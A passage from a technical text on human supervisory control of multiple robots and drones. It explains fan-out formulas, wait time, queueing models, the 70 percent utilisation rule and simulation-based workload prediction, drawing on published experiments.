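The third competition was the scrolling test, which repeated the first on a smaller display. Fan-out fell to 1.12 for simple robots, 2.47 for bounce robots and 3.97 for plan robots. Interaction effort was no longer uniform. It was 4.48 for simple robots, 3.47 for bounce robots and 3.63 for plan robots. People with simple robots were almost fully occupied with one robot and spent most of their time entering commands, while those with more capable robots spent more of their time planning.

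In a fourth competition, Olsen and Wood varied activity time by changing the robots' speed.

| Robot | Speed | Mean fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 3.05 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.09 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| Bounce | 3 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
| Bounce | 6 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Bounce | 9 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
| Bounce | 12 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| Bounce | 15 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

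A fan-out of 0.89 means users could not keep even one of the fastest simple robots moving all the time. The neglect-time formula cannot give a result below 1, because it includes the robot receiving attention whether or not that robot is working.

For bounce robots, interaction effort fell along with fan-out. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with fewer active robots spent less time monitoring and switching between them. If so, an interaction time measured with a few robots will be too short for a larger team. Predicting the fan-out of the slowest bounce robots from the interaction effort of the fastest would give about 5.4, compared with the measured 4.44.

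### How interaction time grows with the team

A larger team affects the four parts of an interaction (choosing a robot, taking in its situation, planning, and expressing the plan) differently. Choosing a robot takes longer because there are more to compare. Olsen and Goodrich estimate that the time to find one that needs help grows somewhere between logarithmically and linearly with the number of robots, and that finding the best one to help could take longer still.

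Software can reduce this work by presenting the robots in a fixed order, but then the robot in most trouble may have to wait its turn. It can also rank them by apparent need, but this works badly if the ranking is poor. For example, a robot with a broken wheel makes no progress, so it might stay at the top of the list long after the operator should have given up on it.

After choosing a robot, the operator has to work out or remember what it was doing and what surrounds it. A forward-facing camera does not show what is to the side or behind. In mixed teams, the operator must also recall what this particular robot can do. Automatic selection may slow this step, since the operator may not know why the software picked that robot. Olsen and Goodrich think this step is probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

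Planning depends mainly on how difficult the task is and how well the operator understands and trusts the robot, so the number of robots has little effect on it. Expressing the plan means translating an intended movement into control inputs, which is a matter of interface design. The physical effort of entering the command is rarely the main difficulty.

An analyst can account for interaction time that grows with the number of drones. Suppose the 10-second interaction time in the earlier example came from tests with one drone, and each additional drone adds one second for choosing which drone to attend to and catching up on its situation. With five drones, each interaction takes 14 seconds, so dealing with the other four takes 56 seconds, which fits within the 60-second neglect time. With six drones, each interaction takes 15 seconds and dealing with the other five takes 75 seconds, which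 is too long, so the ceiling falls from seven drones to five.

The same problem makes very high ceilings doubtful. Dividing running time by intervention time for the four tasks in *Reverse to Advance* gives ceilings from 32 to 117 robots. But those times come from one robot working alone, so they leave out the time an operator would need to choose among dozens of robots and remember what each one was doing.

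## Subtracting the time drones spend waiting for the operator

The maximum of seven drones in the earlier example holds only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, two drones may need help within the same few seconds, and one of them has to wait.

A drone that has stopped making progress may also wait on the screen for some time before the operator notices that it needs help.

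### Adding wait time to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell revised the neglect-time formula by adding wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time is the sum of two delays. A drone waits *in the queue* while the operator finishes helping another drone. If two drones lose their routes at the same moment and each takes 10 seconds to redirect, one of them waits 10 seconds. A drone waits *unnoticed* when the operator does not realise that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute unnoticed waits to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Overwork or boredom can cause this loss, and the resulting delay can last from seconds to minutes.

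Any time a drone loses during the interaction itself is already part of IT, so it should not be added again as wait time.

Suppose the drones in the earlier example, with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, wait an average of 10 seconds for the operator to notice them and 5 seconds in the queue each time they need help. The estimate is then 60 / (10 + 15) + 1 = 3.4, so the operator could supervise about three drones instead of seven.

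Separating the two waits helps a designer decide what to change. Shorter interactions reduce the time other drones spend in the queue. An alarm can reduce unnoticed waits, but it doesn't help when the operator already knows about the problem and is busy elsewhere.

The formula treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. But during a queue wait the operator is working on another drone, whose interaction time the formula already includes, so those seconds are counted twice and the estimate comes out lower. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

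### Twelve operators with four aircraft each

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom were military officers or officer trainees. Nine of the 12 had some flying experience, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences in two 30-minute sessions. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the operator had to change the plans when, for example, a new target or threat appeared. There were seven such changes in the low-workload session and 13 in the high-workload session.

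Each participant used one of four levels of decision support:

| Level | Support |
|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | The same information on a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for delaying targets |
| Superactive | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

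The mean wait was 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds unnoticed. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full technical report, shows that these are totals for a half-hour session, not the length of a typical delay. Unnoticed waits ranged from 10 to 831 seconds per session. These totals can be used in the formula only after dividing them by the number of times an aircraft needed help.

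Unnoticed waits made up 63 percent of all waiting at low workload and 72 percent at high workload. Waiting in the queue rose from 5 to 11 percent of the total, and the rest happened during interactions.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the high-workload sessions into their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of support. In the example with a ceiling of seven drones, an average wait of about 7 seconds per request would reduce capacity by 36 percent, and a wait of about 36 seconds would reduce it by 67 percent. These reductions were calculated rather than observed, since everyone in the experiment supervised exactly four aircraft.

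The active level produced the worst results, although it gave operators more help than the passive level. Operators at the active level became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods that the software predicted. Many kept asking to move a target's deadline while other aircraft needed attention, even when the deadline was so close that approval was unlikely. At high workload, aircraft at the active level spent significantly longer in the queue than those at the superactive level.

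Some of the waiting classed as unnoticed may have been deliberate. Cummings and Mitchell describe it as time when an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues give a broader scoring rule, which counted a wait as unnoticed if the aircraft was not receiving attention and the operator did not turn to it promptly after finishing with another. This could include aircraft that an overloaded operator had given up on, and an alarm would not help in those cases. One participant left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes while keeping two others close to their best routes. Another did badly with all four aircraft while trying to keep them going, then improved sharply with three after abandoning the fourth.

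The experiment's biggest weakness is its size. Only three people used each level of support, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the result for that level considerably. The differences in unnoticed waiting between the four levels were not statistically significant overall, so the figures of 36 and 67 percent and the ranking of the levels are rough. The finding that aircraft spent much longer waiting unnoticed than waiting in the queue is more secure, because it held at both workloads and did not depend on comparing groups of three.

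In a later experiment with 74 participants, described in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, waits caused by inattention were longer when operators were busier, which supports part of this account. Adding drones can therefore lengthen both kinds of wait, and a wait measured with four drones will probably underestimate the wait with eight.

### When the machine fires unless vetoed

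Of the four levels, the superactive level is closest to the on-the-loop supervision now proposed for many drones. When an aircraft was at its target at the right time, the software armed and fired the weapon automatically. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a countdown box appeared beside the timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, which the operator could use to stop the action. The operator also had to judge whether each attack was still appropriate and change the routes when plans changed.

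The level of automation that took over the routine arming and firing commands had the shortest total waits and the best scores on several measures of performance. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent, mainly because operators did not always notice when an aircraft was waiting for them to deal with something unexpected.

Operators did not veto reliably. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target after an aircraft had orders to attack it, and a red message and a sound alerted the operator. Operators at the superactive level correctly stopped an action 13 times. They used the veto box for only five of these, and for the other eight they removed the target from the aircraft's route, which took more steps. Several other times they failed to intervene, and the aircraft destroyed a target it should have spared.

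Across all four levels there were eight such errors, seven of them at high workload. The manual and superactive levels had more than the other two, but eight errors are too few to show that the levels differ. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators at the superactive level had become complacent about arming and firing, which they regarded as the machine's job.

Wait time is a poor measure of these mistakes. The time an aircraft spent arming and firing at a cancelled target did count as waiting, but each step took only 3 to 7 seconds, so a wrongly destroyed target could leave the capacity estimate almost unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues recognise the general problem that waiting may do no measurable harm until a single event, such as bombing the wrong target, makes the harm severe.

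Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ruff and others in which people supervised four simulated aircraft under different time limits for overriding the automation. Shorter veto windows increased workload and worsened performance. Participants also tended to carry out the proposed action themselves before the machine could, so they kept doing much of the work that the automation was meant to remove.

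Queues reduce the time an operator has to veto an action, because the countdown starts when the announcement appears, not when the operator reads it. If each check takes 10 seconds and an announcement has three others ahead of it, its 30-second veto window closes before the operator has looked at it.

### Calculating the queue

The revised formula needs a measured wait time, which normally requires an experiment with several drones. With queueing theory, one can estimate the queue wait from neglect time and interaction time alone. The usual model is the finite-source queue, also called the machine repair model. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) describes it as a factory where a fixed number of machines run until they break down and one repairman fixes them in the order they failed.

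Here the drones are the machines, the operator is the repairman, neglect time is the average time between breakdowns, and interaction time is the average repair time. "Finite-source" means that the requests for attention come from a fixed number of drones. A waiting drone can't join the queue a second time, so the queue can never be longer than the team.

The standard version assumes that both times follow an exponential distribution, so short times are common and a few are very long. Under this assumption, a drone that has just received help is as likely to need it again in the next second as one that has been working for five minutes. That is reasonable for unpredictable problems such as obstacles, but not for scheduled events such as battery changes.

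For a team of N drones, the share of time in which the operator has nothing to do is:

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − n)!] × (IT / NT)ⁿ

The Σ means adding up the terms for every n from 0 to N, where n is the number of drones being helped or waiting. The other results follow from P₀:

utilisation = 1 − P₀

average queue wait = N × IT / utilisation − NT − IT

With seven drones, a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10, the calculation goes as follows:

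1. IT / NT is 10 / 60, or one-sixth.
2. The term for n = 0 is 1. For n = 1 it is 7 × 1/6, or 1.167. For n = 2 it is 7 × 6 × (1/6)², also 1.167.
3. The remaining terms are 0.972, 0.648, 0.324, 0.108 and 0.018, which brings the total to 5.404.
4. P₀ is 1 / 5.404, or 0.185, so utilisation is 81.5 percent.
5. The average queue wait is 70 / 0.815 − 70, or about 16 seconds.

The same method gives these results for other team sizes:

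| Drones | Utilisation | Average queue wait | Requests waiting over 30 seconds | Drones working unattended, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.0% | 5.4 seconds | 4% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64.0% | 8.2 seconds | 7% | 3.8 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 11.6 seconds | 12% | 4.4 |
| 7 | 81.5% | 15.9 seconds | 19% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 87.8% | 21.1 seconds | 28% | 5.3 |

Under the simple formula, an operator supervising the maximum of seven drones is always busy, while six drones work unattended and none waits. With random timing, the operator is idle nearly a fifth of the time, yet the average drone waits longer for attention than the interaction takes. Nearly one request in five waits more than 30 seconds.

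Each added drone increases the work done, but by less than the one before. The eighth drone raises the average number working unattended by only about 0.4, and it makes the others wait longer. Whether the extra drone is worthwhile depends on what happens to a drone while it waits. If it can hover safely, it loses only some search time, but if it keeps flying towards a hazard, it may be destroyed.

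These results can also supply the queue wait in Cummings and Mitchell's formula. The wait depends on team size, so the analyst has to assume a size and check that the formula gives at least that many drones. For a team of four, it gives 60 / 15.4 + 1, or 4.9, which is enough. For a team of five, it gives 60 / 18.2 + 1, or 4.3, which is too few. The formula therefore supports four drones here, even before any allowance for unnoticed waits.

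The model is easy to adjust when the times are less variable. If every interaction takes about the same time, the queue will be shorter than the exponential version predicts. The queue will be longer than predicted if a common cause, such as a loss of satellite navigation, affects several drones at once, because the model assumes that drones fail independently.

### The 70 percent rule

A common rule of thumb is to keep an operator's utilisation below 70 percent. In the example, the operator is busy 64.0 percent of the time with five drones and 73.5 percent with six, so the rule allows five. Adding up the drones' attention demands would allow only four, because each drone takes one-seventh of the operator's time and five would take 71 percent. The queue model gives a lower utilisation because drones that are waiting do not generate new requests.

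*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the rule to a 1978 study of air traffic control by Schmidt. Using simulations and a queueing model, Schmidt found that the average delay to a controller's tasks rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 percent. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain reported that people redirecting cruise missiles in flight performed significantly worse above 70 percent utilisation. The same figure appeared in a 2010 study of operators using planning software to control several uncrewed aircraft.

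In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, errors increased steadily with utilisation, and performance did not suddenly decline at 70 percent. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working continuously between short breaks. The researchers calculated utilisation from the start of the latest break, so it rose from about 33 percent early in a work period to 90 percent at the end. On the fitted line, the probability of an error was about 30 percent at a utilisation of 50 percent, 33 percent at 70 and 36 percent at 90.

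That result does not disprove the rule, because every work period averaged 90 percent utilisation over its full length and nobody worked at a steady 50 or 70 percent. High utilisation also always came after a longer spell of work, so the effects of utilisation and time worked are hard to separate. Still, the result suggests treating 70 percent as a planning margin, not as a point below which operators are safe. The queue model has no abrupt change at 70 percent either, since the average wait in the table rises smoothly from four drones to eight.

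An average can also hide short periods of overload. An operator who is busy for 14 minutes and then idle for six has the same 70 percent utilisation as one whose six idle minutes are spread across short breaks after each task. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model that predicts overload as a mission unfolds.

The rule can mislead when drones wait unnoticed. Suppose the operator in the example takes an average of 20 seconds to notice each problem. Drones then spend longer doing nothing useful and make fewer requests, so the operator looks less busy. With five drones, utilisation falls from 64 to 52 percent, and the average number working unattended falls from 3.8 to 3.1. Seven drones would now keep the operator 69 percent busy and pass the test, even though each request would wait an average of 31 seconds for attention. A trial that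 measures utilisation should therefore also record how long each problem lasted before the operator responded.

A log of commands may not capture the work of watching for problems. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* argues that most earlier studies mixed monitoring with direct interaction, which made their estimates of capacity inconsistent. To isolate monitoring, its researchers had 24 people watch between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting. Coventry University reported that five vehicles were enough for efficient operation without overwhelming the operator. This matches the five drones in the example only by coincidence. An operator who also had to help the vehicles could probably manage fewer.

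### Letting software choose which robot to help

If robots can report their own problems, software can decide which one the operator should help next. In theory, the order can make a large difference to how long robots wait. Suppose one problem takes 30 seconds to fix and another takes 5. The robot helped second waits 30 seconds if the operator starts with the longer problem, but only 5 if the operator starts with the shorter one. Always taking the shortest problem first gets the most problems fixed in a given time, provided the operator works equally well in any order.

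Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested that proviso in two experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots (*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*). Operators looked for victims in the robots' video and drove failed robots back onto their routes.

In one experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots with three different displays. One had no alarms, one listed every failed robot and let the operator choose, and one showed a single alarm at a time in order of arrival. People found similar numbers of victims with all three displays, but they were significantly quicker to select a robot after a victim came into view with the full list than with single alarms. The total delay over a session was 1,303 seconds with the list, 1,548 with single alarms and 1,559 with no alarms. All failures were equally difficult, so handling them in order of arrival should have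 worked as well as choosing from the list.

In the other experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots that could fail in four ways, each taking a different length of time to fix. One display again listed all the failures. The others showed one failure at a time, either in order of arrival or with the shortest job first. Queueing theory predicted that shortest job first would do best.

| Measure | Full list | Shortest job first | Order of arrival |
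|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a robot but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim reports | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 seconds | 478 seconds | 583 seconds |

The number of failures resolved did not differ significantly between shortest job first and the full list, even though this was the measure shortest job first should have improved most. Both did better than order of arrival, though shortest job first did so only marginally. The ranking reversed for missed victims, with the full list doing worst. People also found the full list more frustrating. The number of victims found did not differ between the displays.

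Lewis and colleagues suggest that switching between tasks became harder when operators could not choose the next robot. An operator who chooses can finish a thought, stay in the same part of the map or group similar problems. A single alarm gives little information about the other robots, and the operator has to become familiar with a new situation each time. The order of the alarms may also have conflicted with what operators wanted to do, leading them to use the alarms less. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

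A better queueing order should not raise a fan-out estimate until a trial with real operators has shown the gain. The results on missed victims are still a reason not to dismiss directed attention altogether, since operators who did not have to choose a robot may have had more attention left for the video.

Another option is to reduce the number of requests. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots that recognise a problem decide together whether to join the queue or carry on without help, aiming to reduce the team's total idle time. The model accounts for the consequences when a robot tries to handle a difficult situation alone and fails. For a drone, such a failure may waste a few minutes of searching or lose the aircraft, and the right number of requests depends on how serious the failure would be.

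## Predicting overload with simulated operators

A fan-out of five does not show how much a team would gain or lose by adding a sixth drone, or when the operator will fall behind.

Researchers have studied both questions by recording how people and vehicles behave during a mission and using the recordings to build a simulated operator. A computer can then run the mission thousands of times. The method is called discrete-event simulation because the program moves its clock from one event, such as the end of an interaction, to the next, instead of solving an equation for the average.

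### Three classes of measurement

Crandall and Cummings sort the measurements that such a model needs into three classes:

- *Interaction efficiency* is how well a robot does while the operator is dealing with it. It includes interaction time and the robot's average performance during the interaction.
- *Neglect efficiency* is how well a robot does alone. It includes neglect time and average performance during neglect.
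- *Attention allocation efficiency* is how well the operator divides attention among the robots. It includes the time taken to choose the next robot, the time robots wait unnoticed, and how often the operator picks the robot that it would be best to help.

Average performance shows differences that the times do not. Suppose the performance of two drones falls below a threshold of 0.5 after three minutes. The first declines steadily from 0.8, averaging 0.65, while the second stays at 0.8 until it suddenly fails. Both have the same neglect time, and therefore the same ceiling, but the second drone gets more done.

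The neglect-time formula, NT / IT + 1, does not include attention allocation. Time in the queue depends on all three classes, since robots wait longer when interactions are slow, neglect times are short or the operator makes poor choices.

### A study with two to eight robots

In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, 12 people, ten of them students, sent simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. Each person did one session with each team size (two, four, six and eight robots), then repeated two of the sizes.

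Teams of two robots collected just under eight of the 22 objects on average. The number rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three more than teams of two collected. Larger teams also fetched objects from deeper in the maze, so the count understates the extra work they did. But teams of six and eight lost more robots than the smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings put the fan-out at between four and six, depending on the value of a robot relative to an object.

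*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) also gives the average times in seconds. The last two columns below show the results of applying the two neglect-time formulas to those averages.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Fan-out without waits | Fan-out with waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
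| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Crandall and Cummings report a slightly higher estimate of 2.45 for two robots without waits, but the pattern is the same. The basic formula's estimate nearly doubles depending on which sessions the data come from. Adding wait time makes the estimate steadier but much too low, partly because that version counts time in the queue twice. With eight robots, each one spent half its time waiting.

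Neglect time more than doubled with larger teams, even though the robots were identical. People with two robots used their spare time to correct routes that looked odd, which shortened neglect time. People with eight robots usually let each one run until it reached its goal, and the goals were farther away. A neglect time measured with a small team may therefore reflect the operator's spare time more than how long a drone can work alone.

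Interaction time fell slightly in larger teams, although choosing among more robots should take longer. Choosing took about 1.7 seconds at every team size, possibly because the display put a warning beside any robot that needed help. But Crandall and Cummings estimate that people less often picked the best robot to help as the team grew.

The averages in the table imply that operators were busy about 74 percent of the time with two robots and 93 percent with eight. By the 70 percent rule, even two robots were too many, but teams of four robots did better than teams of two.

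### Predicting one team size from another

Crandall and Cummings also tested whether data from one team size could predict results for the others. Counting the active robots gave a reasonable fan-out estimate of about 4 when eight robots were available, but lower estimates when fewer were available. The method researchers had earlier used to predict the performance of three-robot teams gave a fan-out estimate of 5 from the six-robot data and 3 from the data for each of the other team sizes.

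The researchers then built a simulation from the data for a single team size and ran it 10,000 times to predict how many objects would be collected and how many robots lost at every size. The predictions followed the observed trends but were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes further from the measured one, and those based on two-robot teams were especially poor. Someone planning for six drones per operator should therefore collect data with four or five rather than one or two.

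### How the simulation works

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe a fuller version of the simulation as an algorithm. It starts from a log that records, at each time step, which vehicle the operator is dealing with and what state every vehicle is in. For the maze mission they defined 22 states, such as waiting for a new goal or carrying an object along a known path. The log supplies four kinds of sample:

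- *Interaction:* the sequence of states a vehicle passes through while the operator is dealing with it.
- *Neglect:* the sequence of states it passes through once the operator leaves it.
- *Switching time:* the gap between one interaction and the next, including any time the operator spends just watching.
- *Selection:* the state of the vehicle the operator chose to help, given the states of the whole team.

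The simulated mission then runs as follows:

1. Set the clock to zero and give every vehicle a sequence of states to follow.
2. Draw a switching time. Move the clock forward by that amount and advance every vehicle along its sequence.
3. Draw a selection to decide which vehicle the operator helps.
4. Draw an interaction for that vehicle. Move the clock forward by its length while the other vehicles continue along their own sequences.
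5. Draw a neglect sequence for the vehicle the operator has just left.
6. Return to step 2 and continue until the mission ends, then count the objects collected and the vehicles lost.

The prediction is the average of 5,000 of these missions. The method requires no prior estimate of wait time, because a vehicle that reaches its goal while the simulated operator is busy stays in a waiting state until the operator selects it.

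The program favours samples from similar situations. An interaction or neglect sample must come from a vehicle in the same state, and its weight depends on when in the mission it occurred:

weight = exp(−d² / (2 × 10²))

Here d is the difference in seconds between the simulated time and the time of the sample. The chance of drawing a sample is its weight divided by the total weight of the samples. If three samples match the vehicle's state and have d values of 0, 10 and 20, their weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so the program draws them 57, 35 and 8 percent of the time. For switching times and selections, the weight also depends on how closely the states of the whole team match.

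### Predicting the effect of a redesign

In the test of this model, 64 people each ran the maze mission with two, four, six and eight vehicles. Sixteen had no assistance. Another 16 had a recognition aid that suggested two possible cities and was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. A third group had vehicles that could choose their own goals, and the operator had 15 seconds to override each choice. The last group had both kinds of help.

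Crandall and colleagues built the model only from data on operators without assistance, then edited the samples to represent each improvement. The recognition aid had saved about five seconds per city in a separate test, so they shortened that part of the interactions. For the vehicles that chose their own goals, they ended each idle period after 15 seconds and inserted a recorded sequence of a vehicle setting off. They also scaled the predictions to correct for the model's errors in reproducing the original system.

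The model predicted that both improvements would raise the score by 16 percent with two vehicles and 59 percent with eight. For the recognition aid, every prediction fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the observed result. For the vehicles that chose their own goals, the model predicted the number of objects collected about as well, but it underestimated losses in small teams, and its prediction for two vehicles fell outside the interval. Crandall and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the automation too much, but they did not test this. With both improvements, the predictions were too optimistic at every team size, though only one fell outside its interval.

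With only 16 people per group, a prediction can fall inside the confidence interval fairly easily. But the predictions for the combined system were consistently optimistic, which is a useful warning about editing the samples on the assumption that people would otherwise behave exactly as before.

Crandall and Cummings (2008), in an earlier report also titled *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, also used the logs to see when operators got into trouble, counting interactions minute by minute for those without assistance. Operators with eight vehicles sent an average of more than six into the maze in the first minute, more than they could manage. Towards the end they again sent in too many. In the eighth minute they rerouted vehicles much more often as they tried to get them out, often too late.

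People could have left the extra vehicles outside, and some did. If everyone had, the score should have levelled off after six vehicles instead of apparently falling. A drone unit could face the same problem when batteries run low and several aircraft need to return at once.

### Making delay depend on workload

A simulation can also allow for operators who notice problems more slowly when they are busy. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, added a delay that depends on utilisation:

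time to next request = time the vehicle can run + delay at current utilisation

Nehme expected the delay to follow a U-shaped curve, with the longest delays when operators were overworked or bored.

To measure the curve, Nehme had 74 people supervise five simulated air and underwater vehicles for ten minutes. He measured delay as the time between a threat area appearing on a vehicle's path and the participant's response. Delays were longer at 80 to 90 percent utilisation than at 60 to 70 percent in all three vehicle mixtures tested. At low utilisation, delays rose again in one mixture, as a U-shaped curve would show, but fell in another, so the evidence supports only the high-utilisation side of the curve.

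The delay and the workload affect each other. The earlier team of seven drones had a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. With no delay, its operator would be busy 81.5 percent of the time. If the operator takes 5 seconds to notice a problem at 70 percent utilisation, and one second more for each percentage point above that, this workload implies a delay of 16.5 seconds. But a delay that long reduces the number of requests and lowers utilisation to 71 percent, where the delay would be only about 6 seconds. Repeating the calculation gives a stable delay of about 10 seconds and utilisation of about 75 percent.

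Nehme simulated the maze mission with and without the delay to test how it affected the model's accuracy. Without the delay, the model overestimated both scores and utilisation for teams of four or more. A simple U-shaped curve improved accuracy slightly. The best results came from a curve with no penalty between 30 and 70 percent utilisation and a steep rise outside that range. However, Nehme chose the steepness of that curve to minimise the error on the same data, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

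Donmez, Nehme and Cummings provide stronger support in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They found that the model reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for different teams of vehicles when it used a curve measured in an experiment, apparently the same one with 74 participants.

A model can make a correct prediction from wrong assumptions. When Nehme used data from one mixture of vehicles to predict results for a more varied one, the predicted average wait was correct. But people spent longer on each search task than the model assumed, 27.6 seconds instead of 24.4, and also changed which tasks they did first, and the two errors happened to cancel out.

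### From prediction to staffing decision

Nehme also used the model to choose a team size. For a team made up only of aircraft, it gave these results:

| Aircraft | Targets identified | Average wait for a search task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.0 seconds |
| 2 | 7 | 14.9 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 20.2 seconds |
| 4 | 12 | 28.3 seconds |
| 5 | 14 | 39.4 seconds |

Teams of six and seven aircraft exceeded a 70 percent limit on utilisation. Nehme gave targets a weight of 60 percent and short waits 40 percent, which made four aircraft the best choice. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, five is the best choice on the same figures. The simulation shows how each extra aircraft affects targets and waiting, but the analyst still has to decide how much waiting is acceptable for each additional target.

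Nehme then had 14 people supervise four aircraft and compared them with the earlier group that had supervised five. With four aircraft, the average wait was 19.7 seconds shorter and utilisation was 5.3 percentage points lower, in line with the predicted improvements. The model had also predicted that the four-aircraft team would identify about two fewer targets. It identified 1.5 more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

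### Forecasting overload during a mission

These simulations predict results before a mission begins, whereas the dynamic operator overload model, which Breslow and colleagues developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicts during the mission whether the operator is about to fail. It adapts fan-out by replacing fixed averages with current time limits, and it also uses eye tracking.

Overload depends partly on how soon each drone needs help. Suppose each problem takes 10 seconds to fix and three drones will reach hazards in 12, 25 and 40 seconds. The operator can save all three by helping them in that order. If the times are 12, 15 and 40 seconds, one drone will reach its hazard before the operator can fix its problem, even though the number of drones and the interaction time have not changed. Eye tracking adds another warning sign, because an operator who has not looked at an endangered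 drone may not know about the problem.

Breslow and colleagues measured overload by the damage to simulated aircraft that flew through hazard areas. The model worked well on variations of the original task. The researchers then used it to alert operators when it predicted that they would fail to prevent damage, and the damage rate was half the rate without alerts.

That is a large gain, but the comparison does not show how much of it came from the forecast. A simpler alarm, triggered whenever an aircraft neared a hazard, might also have reduced the damage. The damage rate also does not measure the burden of false alerts, which matters when an operator is already busy. Before using a forecast like this to justify adding drones, a unit would need to know how often the forecast misses a failure and how often it produces a false alert.

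### When a formula is enough

A formula is enough when the proposed number of drones is far from the limit it gives. If the limit is seven drones and someone proposes twenty, a simulation is unlikely to change the decision, as long as the operator must deal with drones one at a time. These simulations are also built on that assumption, so neither method covers group commands. A formula can also show roughly how much shorter interactions would help, provided its data come from a team close to the planned size.

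Simulation is more useful when a system already exists, has detailed logs and faces a limited change, such as one more drone or a faster way of checking images. It can show how results vary with team size and when requests pile up during the mission. The work is mainly in collecting the data and deciding which states to distinguish. Using more states makes the model more precise but leaves fewer samples for each state. Accuracy also depends on carefully measuring how long the operator's tasks take. When Nehme introduced errors of 5 to 20 percent into the inputs, errors in task duration distorted the predicted waits more than errors in how often tasks arose.

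A trial is worth running when a change could alter how people behave, such as letting vehicles choose their own goals. Nehme's follow-up trials needed only 14 and 17 people to check two changes in team size. Trials this small can detect a large change in waiting time, but they can't measure how often a rare and serious mistake occurs. If an operator fails to stop a wrong action in one mission out of 50, there is about a 71 percent chance that this failure won't occur at all in a trial of 17 people flying one mission each.

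## Adjusting for trust, cooperation and group commands

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by timing simulated robots working without an operator. These times were much longer than the periods for which people left the same robots alone in use. Videotapes of the sessions helped explain the difference. When people saw a robot heading for a dead end, they redirected it long before it got stuck. They also doubted that the robots could deal with small obstacles, so they set short goals that they believed the robots could reach.

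Setting needlessly short goals is clearly a matter of trust, and it wastes some of what the robot can do. Redirecting a robot before it enters a dead end may just be good supervision, because the robot is still moving but not making real progress. Both habits reduce the number of robots one person can keep busy.

The simulated robots never crashed, but Olsen and Wood expected real hazards to reduce people's trust and so shorten the time a robot works between commands. They measured activity time instead, which combines the robot's ability with the operator's caution. A short activity time therefore does not show whether to improve the robot or train the operator.

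### What the drone can do and what the operator believes

Perkins and colleagues split neglect time into the time a robot can work without help and the time a person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets the *potential fan-out*, an upper limit. The *actual fan-out* a person achieves falls further below that limit as the gap between the estimate and the robot's ability grows.

The earlier team of seven drones, with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, roughly illustrates the effect. The figures below come from simple arithmetic, not from the new model's equations, and assume that operators return to each drone exactly when they think it needs help.

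| Operator's estimate | Drones the operator can attend to | Drones working unattended, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 | 3 |
| 60 seconds | 7 | 6 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 4.2 |

An operator working from an estimate of 30 seconds is always busy, mostly with drones that do not yet need help, and three of the seven get no attention. A second operator, working from an estimate of 90 seconds, has time to spare while each drone sits idle for 30 seconds of every 100. The second operator would look underworked in a utilisation log, and a manager might respond by adding drones.

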